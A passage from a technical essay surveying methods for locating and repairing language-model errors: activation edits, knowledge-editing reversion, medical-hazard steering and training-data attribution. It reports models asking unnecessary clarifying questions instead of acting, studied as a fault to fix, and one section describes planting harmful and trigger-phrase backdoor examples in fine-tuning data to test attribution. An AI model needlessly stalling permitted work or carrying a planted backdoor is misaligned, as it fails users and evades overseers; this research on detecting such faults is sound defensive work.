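Wang and Veitch started from an existing method for making the language model Alpaca-7B more truthful. The method trains a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads and selects the 16 heads whose probes best distinguish truthful from false answers. It then shifts each selected head's output by the average difference between that head's outputs for truthful and false answers. Wang and Veitch compared editing these heads with editing 16 random sets of 16 heads on TruthfulQA, a collection of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Editing the selected heads worked much better, and editing random heads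 often had no noticeable effect. Most researchers would take this as good evidence that truthfulness depends on the selected heads.

However, the probe and the edit rely on the same activations. Where a probe does badly, the average difference is also likely to be noisy, so the edit may fail only because it uses a poor direction. To rule this out, Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using an objective that favors truthful answers over false ones. At the selected heads, the trained edit worked about as well as the same training applied to the whole model. At random heads, it often worked just as well. They then tried editing one head at a time, using 24 heads chosen at random. For 5 of them, editing that head alone matched the fully trained model. None of these 5 heads had high probe accuracy.

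This result rules out inferring a location from the success of an edit alone. It matters less for edits that nobody has optimized. Training can make almost any head add whatever the later layers need to the residual stream, so the success of an optimized edit shows what the model can be made to do. Sutter and colleagues' flexible alignment maps have the same weakness, but the teleportation edit in the taxi model does not, because it used fixed averages. Truthfulness is also such a broad property that it was never especially likely to have a single location.

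### The same error in five models

Facts and truthfulness are convenient for experiments, but neither group of researchers traced a particular natural mistake. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied a mistake that models make in long calculations, writing a single wrong plus or minus sign but doing the rest correctly. In one case, Qwen-2.5-72B computed the determinant of a 4×4 matrix as 323 instead of 83 because of one minus sign.

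They collected such errors from five models on determinants and integration by parts. At the token just before the wrong sign, they used the logit lens to measure how far the wrong sign was ahead of the right one at each layer. For 70% to 100% of the errors, depending on the model and task, the lead was largest in the last quarter of the network. They then subtracted a "minus" direction from the residual stream. In Llama-3.3-70B, this flipped 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in held-out integration problems. In Phi-4, where the sign appeared equally late, the same edit flipped almost none. About 15 of Phi-4's layers contribute to the sign, and the wrong sign's lead was several times larger than in the other models.

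Even on Llama, where the edit succeeded, it falls short of a repair. It left all 72 correct plus signs unchanged, but it also turned correct minus signs into plus signs. The edit moves the model away from minus whether or not minus is right, so a user would already have to know which signs are wrong.

The layers that Agarwal and colleagues identified are also the same for right and wrong signs, so they show where the models write signs, which may not be where the choice went wrong. The main layer in Llama strengthens whichever sign is already ahead, so when the sign is wrong, an earlier part of the network must have put it ahead. The logit lens might not detect that part, because it reads only information already in the form the output layer uses. The account of Qwen is closer to a diagnosis. Two late layers push toward minus in every case, a third counteracts them when the model writes a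 plus, and errors occur when the third layer doesn't do this.

The difference between Llama and Phi-4 suggests that researchers should test an edit before relying on it. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) reports that, in three models, the location of information was a poor predictor of which steering edits would succeed. The response to a weak trial edit was a much better predictor.

### Edited facts that come back

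An edit can work on one prompt and fail on a slightly different one. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call this superficial editing in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. For example, they edited LLaMA3-8B so that it completed "The President of the United States is" with "Donald Trump" instead of "Joe Biden". When they put the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the same words, the edited model went back to "Joe Biden".

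They tested seven editing methods with three kinds of prefix: a question like this one, a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, and the old answer repeated several times. On the plain prompt, every method made the new answer more likely than the old one in at least about 95% of cases. After the Wikipedia summary, the edited models gave the old answer in 35% to 73% of cases.

Xie and colleagues built the test from cases in which an edit had already reverted, so these figures don't estimate how often edits revert in ordinary use. Each prefix also contains the old answer, so a model might copy it rather than recall it. Their analysis fits this explanation fairly well. The old answer hardly built up at the subject's name in the early layers, while certain attention heads in the late layers brought it to the end of the prompt. When they switched off the most important of these heads in LLaMA3-8B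 after edits with ROME, the probability of the old answer fell from 57% to 36% and that of the new one rose from 16% to 21%. Xie and colleagues conclude that the heads contain the original knowledge, but heads that copy from the prefix could produce the same results. Giving an unedited model a prefix that contains a false answer would show how much of the effect is copying.

Under either explanation, the edited MLP was not the only route to the answer. A researcher who tests a repair only on the prompt that originally failed could easily miss the others.

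### A model that misses medical hazards

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of correcting language models' errors. They gave the models 400 short patient cases and asked whether each contained a hazard that required action. Physicians had judged 144 of the cases hazardous and 256 benign. A program counted a hazard as detected if the model's answer included a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

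Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%. Yet a linear probe on its activations had an AUROC of 98.2%, meaning that the probe scored the hazardous case higher in 98.2% of all possible pairs of a hazardous and a benign case. Basu and colleagues conclude that the model encodes information about nearly all the hazards but often fails to act on it.

They tried three repairs on Qwen. In the first, they set 20 hazard-associated latents in a sparse autoencoder to their average strength in the cases the model had detected. The other two added a steering vector at layer 22 or layer 23. This vector was the average difference between the activations for detected and missed hazards. They tried the fourth on Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through 33,732 labeled medical concepts and detected 35% of the hazards. They changed the activity of the 20 concepts most closely associated with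 each hazard.

The table shows the best result for each repair, with random concepts for comparison. The concept results cover only cases that physicians wrote for the study.

| Repair | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| SAE latents | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Steering vector, layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
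| Steering vector, layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing the hazard concepts did no better than changing random ones. The result in the table comes from switching the hazard concepts off, which should not help if the model uses them to detect hazards. The best repair, the vector at layer 23, produced a net gain of 15 cases but left 76% of missed hazards uncorrected.

#### What the probe may have read

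The probe's score is less impressive than it looks because the cases came from two sources. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real patient messages. A probe that recognized only the source of the text would have an AUROC of

$$\frac{1 + 132/144 - 68/256}{2} \approx 0.83.$$

Basu and colleagues report only a combined score for the physician-written cases and the real messages. Separate scores would show how much the source matters.

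The combined score does limit how much the source can explain. There are $144 \times 256 = 36{,}864$ pairs, and an AUROC of 98.2% leaves about 660 of them in the wrong order. Even if all 660 were among the $132 \times 68 = 8{,}976$ pairs of physician-written cases, the probe would still have ordered about 93% of those pairs correctly. For the real messages, which form only 2,256 pairs, the score could be as low as about 71%. (This treats the cross-validated score as if a single probe had ranked all the cases.)

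The wording of the cases is a bigger problem than their source. The probe already had an AUROC of 96% at the first of the model's 28 layers, before most of the computation, so it may have relied largely on which words appear in a case. If so, the result fails one of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's conditions for a learned world model, which is that no equally simple function can read the state from the raw input. The probe also learned from the physicians' labels what counts as a hazard, while the model had only a short instruction.

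Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and action, but they calculate it by subtracting a detection rate from an AUROC. Converting the model's yes-or-no answers to an AUROC, which also accounts for false alarms, gives a score of about 65% and a gap of about 33 points.

The program that checked the answers also missed many correct ones. The model often wrote that someone should contact the patient's healthcare provider, which didn't match the required phrases. With a better program, the measured detection rate rose from 45% to 73%, and missed hazards fell from 79 to 39. About half of the errors the repairs targeted may therefore not have been errors. A steering vector could also "correct" such a case just by changing the wording of the answer.

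#### What the repairs tested

Basu and colleagues used a poor SAE. They trained it on 62,662 tokens, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 latents. On average, 1,455 latents were active on each token, so the SAE hardly separated one concept from another. They found a statistically significant connection to hazards in 3,695 latents, almost a quarter of the total.

The complete lack of effect is also suspicious. No answer switched between detected and missed, even when Basu and colleagues doubled the strength of the latents or changed random ones. They suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. But the procedure replaces the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, and an imperfect reconstruction would normally change at least a few answers. The edit may not have reached the model's computation at all. Measuring how much the output probabilities changed would be an easy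 way to check.

The steering vectors had an effect, and some evidence suggests it was specific. At strength 5, the layer 23 vector had a net gain of 10 cases, while a random direction had a net loss of 6. At strength 1, neither had any net effect. The best result came at strength 10, but the team did not run a random control at that strength because it ran out of computing time.

Their comparison also leaves out false alarms. A vector that made the model recommend urgent care for everyone would correct all 79 missed hazards and break none of the 65 detections. Without the results for the benign cases, nobody can tell how much of the net gain came from better judgment. The researchers also tested each vector on the same hazards they used to compute it, which probably made the repairs look better.

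The study gives reasonable evidence that a high probe score doesn't make an error easy to correct. It gives much weaker evidence that SAEs or steering can't correct errors.

### A correct belief that has no effect

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) provides better evidence that a model can represent the right state without using it. The models in the study manage a workspace of three items and receive requests such as "Ship the Sam draft now". If there is only one draft for Sam, the model should ship it, but the models often ask which draft the user means. Each such request is paired with an identically worded one in a different workspace, where the request is ambiguous, so a probe can't identify the ambiguous requests from their wording or source.

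The researchers studied five models that asked unnecessary questions but sometimes acted correctly. In four of them, the activations represented the request as clear even when the model asked a question. Changing this representation didn't affect the decision. Changing the activations along another direction, which predicted whether the model was about to ask, turned 72% to 100% of the unnecessary questions into correct actions. Random directions did this in at most one case per model. These four models are like a house network whose kitchen feature is active but unused. The fifth, Phi-4, seemed to have a different fault, because it represented the request differently when it asked unnecessary questions. Aghzal and colleagues couldn't distinguish between these two faults in their web agent.

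The diagnosis also led to a useful temporary repair. Zavattari and colleagues changed the activations only when one probe indicated that the request was clear and another that the model was about to ask a question. In simulations, this removed most of the burden of supervising the model and preserved the questions it was right to ask. Adding an instruction to the prompt increased the burden.

A permanent repair was less reliable. The researchers trained new weights only in the layers where the edit had worked, and compared this with training on the same corrections without that restriction. The restricted training was consistently better on Qwen2.5-3B and worse on three other models. On Phi-4, the result varied between runs. The researchers had written a rule in advance to predict which models would benefit, but it failed, and so did a revised version.

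The task was small and artificial, and a program that knew the right answers supplied the corrections. That makes the failure of the restricted training more striking, because the researchers had unusually good evidence for the error's location and could already correct it there during a run.

### Judging explanations by their use

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should judge interpretability by the decisions and interventions it makes possible outside the field. They rate work on how precisely it specifies an action and how strong the evidence is that the action helps. An intervention should leave unrelated behavior intact, and researchers should compare it with prompting and fine-tuning. Zavattari and colleagues' runtime repair does fairly well by this standard. Basu and colleagues' best repair can't yet meet it because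 its effect on benign cases is unknown.

Orgad and colleagues also argue that an explanation's practical usefulness is evidence that it is true. The editing experiments support this only in part. Wang and Veitch's random heads were useful for changing behavior but didn't explain where it came from, while the late layers in Phi-4 that write the sign gave researchers almost no control over it. Orgad and colleagues count editing methods based on the idea that MLPs store facts among the field's successes. One such method, ROME, does change facts reliably, but Hase and colleagues' results show that this doesn't confirm the locations found by tracing. The proposed standard can handle such cases if researchers strictly apply its criterion that the chosen component must explain the behavior better than the alternatives.

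David Bau has defended curiosity-driven work, arguing that nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to useful actions. Orgad and colleagues accept this. They want the field to track practical results, but they don't demand them from every study. Hase and colleagues still value causal tracing for what it revealed about how models recall facts, even though it didn't help them choose a layer to edit.

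An explanation of a model's errors can be useful even if it doesn't lead to a successful edit. If Rahmani is right that tokenization causes CWM's errors with strings, developers could divide text differently in the next version. Basu and colleagues suggest using their probe to flag cases for human review. If the probe also works on real messages alone, this could help patients even if nobody finds a way to steer the model. Both uses would count as actions under Orgad and colleagues' definition, which requires a decision that people would not otherwise have made but does not require a change to the model.

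## Tracing errors to training data

Editing a model's activations or weights doesn't change its training data, so the next model trained on that data may learn the same error. Suppose the house network wrongly outputs "north" from the kitchen. Training-data attribution estimates how much each training walk contributed to that output.

The most direct method is counterfactual retraining, which means retraining the model on altered data and comparing the results. To measure the contribution of one walk, a researcher would leave it out, train a second network and check the probability that network assigns to "north". Doing this for each of a million walks would take a million training runs. An influence function estimates the results of all those runs from the existing model.

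### The influence function

Let $L(\theta, z)$ be the loss of a model with weights $\theta$ on a training example $z$. Training looks for the weights that minimize the average loss over $n$ examples. Suppose it finds them, and call them $\theta^*$. The gradient of the average loss is zero there, because the gradients of the individual examples cancel out. The estimate then takes three steps:

1. Removing $z$ upsets the balance. Each example counts for $1/n$ of the average, so the remaining gradient is $-\frac{1}{n}\nabla L(\theta^*, z)$.
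2. The weights move until the gradient is zero again. They move a short way where the loss curves steeply and a long way where it is nearly flat. The Hessian $H$, a matrix of second derivatives, records this curvature in every direction, so the weights change by about $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(\theta^*, z)$.
3. This movement changes the loss on the query $q$, the output that the researcher wants to explain (here, "hall, east, north"). For a small movement, the change is the movement times the gradient of the query loss.

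Together, these steps give

$$\Delta L(q) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(\theta^*, q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(\theta^*, z).$$

A positive value means that the model would assign the query a lower probability without $z$, so $z$ supported the output. Researchers usually drop the factor $1/n$, which is the same for every example.

The smallest useful example is a model with a single weight $\theta$ that always predicts $\theta$. Its loss on a number $x$ is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$, so training it on 1, 2 and 9 sets $\theta$ to their mean, 4. Removing the 9 lowers the mean to 1.5, a change of −2.5. The formula uses the gradient for the 9, which is $4 - 9 = -5$, and a curvature of 1, and predicts a change of $-5/3 \approx -1.67$.

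The predicted movement is in the right direction but a third too short, because removing the 9 also removes a third of the curvature and the formula still uses the old value. With three million numbers instead of three, the difference would be negligible.

The last step can also introduce an error. Suppose the query is the number 1. The model's loss on it is 4.5 and the gradient is 3, so the formula predicts that removing the 9 will change the loss by $3 \times (-1.67) = -5$. But the loss can't fall by more than 4.5, and the true change is −4.375. The formula overshoots because it assumes the slope is constant, while the loss actually levels off.

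### What neural networks break

The average has exactly one best value, and training finds it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, list several ways in which neural networks differ:

- The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, but developers rarely train a network for that long.
- It assumes that the loss curves upward in every direction. Networks have directions in which the loss is flat, where the inverse of the Hessian doesn't exist, and others in which it curves downward. The usual remedies make the calculation possible, but they also change what it estimates, so the result no longer matches the effect of removing an example.
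- It treats the effect of removing an example as a fixed quantity. Two training runs on the same data can produce different networks, and this variation can hide the effect of a single example.
- It considers one example at a time and can miss effects that only a group of examples has.

The calculation is also impossible at full size. A network with 100 million weights has a Hessian with $10^{16}$ entries, so every practical method replaces it with something smaller.

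### Approximating the curvature

The Hessian matters because some directions in the space of weights affect almost every example. Suppose the house network had only two directions. The first affects how well it predicts walks in general and has a curvature of 100. The second affects only what it predicts in the kitchen and has a curvature of 1. The query's gradient is $(10, 2)$. Walk A, which never enters the kitchen, has the gradient $(10, 0)$, and walk B, which passes through the kitchen, has $(2, 3)$.

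Multiplying the gradients directly gives A a score of 100 and B a score of 26. Dividing each direction's contribution by its curvature gives A $100/100 = 1$ and B $20/100 + 6/1 = 6.2$. Without this correction, walks unrelated to kitchens fill the top of the ranking.

Sindlinger and colleagues compare three approximations. Their versions all compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers and compare only the gradients' directions, so that a few examples with very large gradients don't dominate.

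GradSim makes no correction at all and scores examples by the similarity of the raw gradients. It is by far the cheapest.

TrackStar estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients themselves. Directions that recur in many examples or queries count for less.

K-FAC approximates the actual curvature one layer at a time. An example's gradient for a layer is the product of the layer's input and the error signal passed back from later layers. K-FAC treats these as statistically independent, so it can store two small tables instead of one enormous one. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full table has $10^{12}$ entries, while K-FAC's two tables have a million each. A refinement called EK-FAC corrects some of the error from assuming independence. In a small comparison, K-FAC and EK-FAC produced almost the same rankings (a correlation of at least 0.97).

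#### Following the training run

Another family of methods avoids the assumption that training reached a minimum. These methods start at the step $s$ when the model trained on $z$ and follow the effect forward to the last step $T$:

$$\Delta L(q) \approx \eta_s\, \nabla L(\theta_T, q)^{\top} \Big[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t)\Big] \nabla L(\theta_s, z),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate (the size of the training step) and $H_t$ the curvature at step $t$. The example's gradient shifts the weights at step $s$, and each later step passes on a modified version of that shift.

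This formula describes plain gradient descent, but most developers train with AdamW, which averages recent gradients and scales the step separately for each weight. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu et al., 2026) derives a version for AdamW and compares both versions with the results of leaving examples out of training. At the lowest learning rates tested, the AdamW version raised the rank correlation with those results from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 and from 0.33 to 0.67 for Llama 3.2-1B. For a small image network at a high learning rate, the correlation rose only from 0.015 to 0.090. The remaining error comes mostly from treating each step's response as linear, and it grows with the learning rate and the number of steps that follow.

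These comparisons are an easier test than retraining from scratch. Deng and colleagues left an example out of a single update and kept the rest of the run the same, so a high correlation is weak evidence of what would happen in a new run with different random choices.

### Activations, components and built-in tags

Some methods look for training examples that resemble the error inside the model, rather than estimating the effect of removing each example. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, RepT. It represents each example as a vector with two parts: the activation at the end of the prompt, and the gradient that shows how to change the activation at the start of the answer to make that answer more likely. Training examples get high scores if their vectors point in nearly the same direction as the bad answer's vector.

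Researchers tested RepT by planting harmful examples in ordinary instruction data and fine-tuning three models on the mixture. On average, at least 99% of the ten examples RepT ranked highest were planted. A gradient method called LESS reached 90% to 98%, and a standard influence function reached at most 4%. Among the top 250, RepT still scored at least 96%, while LESS fell below 30%. RepT did equally well at finding examples that taught a model to misbehave after a trigger phrase, and no other method exceeded 25% on that task.

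Models trained on clean data seldom showed the behavior, so the planted examples did cause it. But those examples also formed a group that differed sharply from the harmless instructions around them, and RepT may have found them for that reason alone. All six methods tested use gradients, so the comparison doesn't show whether a simple text search would also have worked. In the house, most training walks resemble each other, and the ones that taught the network a false door may not stand out.

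#### The data behind a component

The methods described so far start from an output, but a researcher who has already found a faulty component can start from that component instead. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) replaces the query loss in the influence function with a measure of what the component does, and restricts the gradients and the curvature to that component's weights.

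They applied this to induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "A B" and later "A", the head makes the model more likely to predict "B" next. The most influential training texts were full of repetition, such as LaTeX, XML and strings of meaningless characters. Chen and colleagues then retrained four small models with 14 to 160 million weights. Leaving out the most influential texts, at most 10% of the data, delayed or weakened the formation of the heads, and repeating those texts sped it up. Leaving out or repeating random texts had almost no effect.

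This is good evidence that the scores identify texts that matter. But when Chen and colleagues removed those texts, the models still eventually formed heads about as strong as those in the other models. The heads developed to some extent even when the researchers blocked learning from a random 95% of the examples. Chen and colleagues call the heads a collective property of the training data, since the influential texts mainly affect how quickly the heads form.

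If someone identified the heads that write the taxi model's position signal, the same method could show which rides shaped them.

#### Tags learned during training

Developers can also prepare for attribution before anything goes wrong. *DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tagged each of five training datasets and trained two models with 8 billion weights to add the right tag to their answers whenever the prompt began with a special token. Without that token, the models answered normally.

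On new questions, the tags were right about 96% of the time. A separate classifier with 1 billion weights, which Mo and colleagues trained to recognize the datasets, was right about 98% of the time. When they made the models answer with a single letter, which leaves little text to analyze, the tags remained accurate, but the classifier and the other outside methods lost much of their accuracy.

A tag is the model's prediction of which dataset the exchange resembles, and nobody checked it by removing a dataset and retraining. A tag also can't identify an individual training example. Mo and colleagues chose to tag whole datasets because they think complex behavior usually comes from the general character of the data, and because developers normally filter or remove data by source. But each taxi model learned from one set of routes, so all its errors would have the same tag.

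### Retraining without a property

Tests with planted data show whether a method can find unusual examples. Sindlinger and colleagues designed a stricter test around properties that occur naturally in text:

1. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and split the training data into sentences that have it and sentences that don't.
2. They trained one model on everything and another without the sentences that have the property.
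3. They kept only the questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, since the removed sentences must have made the difference there.
4. They checked whether the influence scores for those questions pointed to the removed sentences.

Each question pairs a correct sentence with a nearly identical wrong one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The researchers ranked training sentences by how much more they supported the correct version than the wrong one, which removes the effect of whatever the two versions have in common.

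The baseline for the influence scores was BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 doesn't use the model, so an influence method that can't beat it is hard to justify for finding relevant text.

The models were versions of GPT-2 trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. The next table shows the results for the largest training sets. The "top ten" column gives the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that had the property, using the best of the three influence methods:

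| Property | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, property removed | Top ten | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% | Worse |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | At most 51% | About equal |
| "Not playing anymore", not "playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | At most 51% | Worse |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% | 100% |
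| Facts, general text | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% | Worse |

K-FAC did best on all four kinds of grammar. TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind, and GradSim was consistently the weakest. So the curvature correction helps, as the example with two walks suggests.

The amount of training data made only a modest difference, except for reflexives such as "himself", where models trained on less data recovered considerably more of the relevant sentences. With more data, K-FAC increasingly ranked related sentences highly, such as "the boy hurt his knee", which has no reflexive but connects a boy with the word "his".

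BM25 scored perfectly on reflexives because the correct and incorrect sentences differ by one word, so the search only has to find "himself". Comparing the two sentences in this way understates BM25's performance on facts. The difference between "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" is only "France" against "Germany", and any sentence about France matches. BM25 improved considerably when the researchers searched with the correct sentence alone.

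#### What the misses mean

Facts were the hardest to attribute, and the retraining suggests why. The reported accuracies imply that the full model had learned about 113 of the 601 facts that its general text supported. The filtered model lost only 52 of these and retained the other 61 or so, although the researchers had removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact, and many that mentioned only one. Perhaps the filter missed some sentences, or the model learned these facts from related text.

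In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences that K-FAC ranked in the top ten mentioned only half of the fact, for example Paris but not France. Another 19% mentioned both halves. Some high scores are clearly artifacts of the method. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." scored well because comparing only gradient directions gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

But many of the sentences about Paris may have helped. A model can answer a question about Paris partly because it has learned which names are common and tend to go together. The test counts these sentences about Paris as misses because they lack the property, but that doesn't prove they had no influence. To find out, researchers would have to remove them too and retrain the model.

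Sindlinger and colleagues conclude that the scores usually identify relevant data, which fits their results. The weaker categories matter more for debugging, because someone who follows the scores there will mostly read sentences that hint at the answer without stating it. They tested only one architecture, with one training run for each amount of data.

Results for larger models are similar. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used EK-FAC to rank 5 million documents by influence for two models with 7 and 35 billion weights. For factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, they found the answer in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one.

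These percentages are not simple success rates. The 5 million documents were a sample of the training data, so the document that taught the model a fact may not have been among them. The researchers also chose the questions so that each model got half of them wrong.

For arithmetic and algebra, the answer almost never appeared among the influential documents, even when it occurred elsewhere in the sample. The top documents often demonstrated a method instead, such as code for calculating a slope. A document that influenced one slope problem usually influenced others too. If a model misapplies a rule, the mistake may not appear in any document.

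### Why benchmarks disagree

BM25 beats influence functions on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that it is hard to say why, because these benchmarks differ in several ways at once. They built a benchmark in which they could change one property at a time. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight model on invented facts, for example that a function called `f2` always returns `v2`, so that it could have learned the answers only from their documents.

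Repetition was a major cause of failure. The TRAK method recovered about 90% of the right documents when there was one document per fact, but less than 10% when there were 50. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45% over the same change. When Yu and colleagues added documents that were worded like the questions but concerned other functions, TRAK's score dropped to nearly zero. BM25 did well throughout because the function names are distinctive.

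They trace much of the problem to the loss. Under the usual loss, the gradient for a token with predicted probability $p$ contains the factor $1 - p$. A token predicted with 50% confidence keeps half of its gradient, while one predicted with 99% keeps a hundredth. The tokens that state a well-learned fact therefore contribute almost nothing to the score, which averages them with everything else in the document.

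Yu and colleagues replaced the loss with one without this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact, the simplest gradient method went from recovering 1% of the right documents to all of them. Across methods and settings, the two changes together added 35 to 72 percentage points. The new loss also improved results on an older benchmark that checks scores by retraining, so its benefits aren't limited to invented functions.

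However, some of the original "failures" may be correct estimates of the effect of removing a document. If 50 documents state the same fact, removing one hardly changes the model, so an accurate method should give each of them a low score. Yu and colleagues' version is better at finding where a fact is stated, which is usually what someone debugging a model wants, but it no longer estimates the effect of removing one document.

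#### Which counterfactual a score refers to

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that an influence score is ambiguous until the researcher specifies the behavior to explain, the change to the data, and the training that follows the change. For instance, GradSim is a poor estimate of the effect of removing an example and training to a new minimum, but a good estimate of the effect of one extra training step on that example.

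They tested this on a simple image classifier, where they could calculate the effects of training examples almost exactly. Ranking examples by their effect on the loss gave a very different order from ranking them by their effect on the score of the right answer. The ranking for a single training step was almost unrelated to the ranking for training to a new minimum. Better approximations can't resolve these disagreements, because the exact answers also differ.

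For the house network, the researcher should probably try to explain the preference for "north" over "west", rather than the loss on "north" alone. Otherwise, many of the top-ranked walks may be ones that make all short continuations more likely. In a world with known rules, the researcher can always supply the right move for this comparison.

### Deleting examples or rewriting them

If the scores identify the examples behind an error, deleting those examples and retraining should reduce it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea on how readily a model says that it doesn't know. The team, which includes all three researchers behind the study of induction heads, scored the examples used to fine-tune four models with 1 to 7 billion weights, then changed the 2.5% with the highest or lowest scores and trained again.

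Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had small, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Changing the weight by other amounts didn't help. Luo and colleagues then kept the questions in these examples but rewrote the answers. The models declined to answer more often when the new answers were refusals and less often when the new answers were confident. Rewriting random examples had a much weaker effect.

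The scores therefore identify useful places to intervene, but they don't show that the original examples caused the behavior. If those examples had caused it, deleting them should have had a clearer effect. Wang and Veitch's edits to attention heads had the same limitation. A developer can still use the rewritten examples to change the model, but finding out why it behaves as it does requires another test.

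Two differences may explain why deletion worked for induction heads and not here. Chen and colleagues removed up to four times as large a share of the data as Luo and colleagues did, and they measured how fast a specific component formed. Luo and colleagues measured a broad habit that many other examples and the model's original training also affect.

### Errors that many examples cause together

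World models may be especially prone to errors of this second sort. If the house network outputs "north" because "north" usually follows "east" in its training text, thousands of walks contribute to the error. Removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each has a tiny score. The highest scores may then depend mainly on noise.

Adding up the scores doesn't solve this. For example, the mean of 1, 2, 9 and 9 is 5.25. Removing one 9 lowers it by 1.25, but removing both lowers it by 3.75, three times as much. The influence function predicts a drop of only 0.94 for each 9, or 1.88 in total, which is half the true effect. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, give the same warning about language models, and add that removing a document, changing its weight and changing the data mixture are separate interventions. An estimate for one doesn't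 carry over to the others.

Researchers tried to make a small model less toxic by removing documents from its training data. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest influence on toxicity reduced it by at most 10%. Dropping half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Most of each document was harmless, and the scores had mixed toxic passages with common words and isolated oddities in harmless documents. When the researchers separated the toxic passages from the rest and discouraged the model from learning roughly 2% of the tokens, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10.

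For a world model, it therefore makes sense to trace errors to kinds of walks or transitions, and the best test is to retrain without one kind or with more of it. The comparison between taxi models trained on random walks and on shortest paths was an experiment of this sort. Influence scores could help choose which kinds to test. If most of the high-scoring walks for "north" contain "east, north", the researcher could train a network on data in which that sequence is rarer and see whether the error disappears. Repeating the training with different random starting weights would show whether the change exceeds the normal variation between runs.

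Tracing errors to training data is feasible for small world models. Sindlinger and colleagues used about 1,730 GPU hours for their entire project, including failed runs. Ruis and colleagues note that, for a large language model, ranking all the training data for a single question would take about as much computation as training the model.

Keyword search is a weaker baseline in such worlds than in ordinary text. BM25 ignores word order, so it scores "hall, east, west, north" and "hall, east, north, west" the same, although the first walk ends in the bedroom and the second runs into a wall. All the walks also use the same few words.

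### Situations the data lacks

Attribution has a more basic difficulty when an error is caused by something missing from the training data. This is probably why DIAMOND's Counter-Strike simulator lets players jump a second time in mid-air. An attribution method can't score a recording that doesn't exist. It would probably rank ordinary jumps highest, since the simulator learned from them what the jump button does. Those recordings are accurate, and deleting them would make the simulator worse.

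The same would happen in the house if every training walk stopped on reaching the kitchen. The network would have to guess the exits from what it had learned about other rooms. An influence function might trace "north" to walks that go north from the hall, and a researcher reading them would find no mistakes. But if all the influential walks are correct and none leaves the kitchen, the problem is probably a gap in the data.

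The formula can also estimate the effect of adding an example, since its derivation works for any text, including text the researcher has just written. Reversing the sign gives the predicted effect of adding "hall, east, west" to the training data. This prediction is least reliable for unfamiliar situations, because a surprising example has a large gradient and moves the weights far from where the formula is accurate. The formula could still help researchers choose the best candidate examples to add before retraining.

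Someone has to identify possible gaps in the training data before the influence function can compare them. For the house, a program can list every room and door and check which ones the walks never visit. Alonso and colleagues noticed the double jump because they knew the real game. A language model's training data lacks countless situations, so the comparison covers only the ones somebody proposes.
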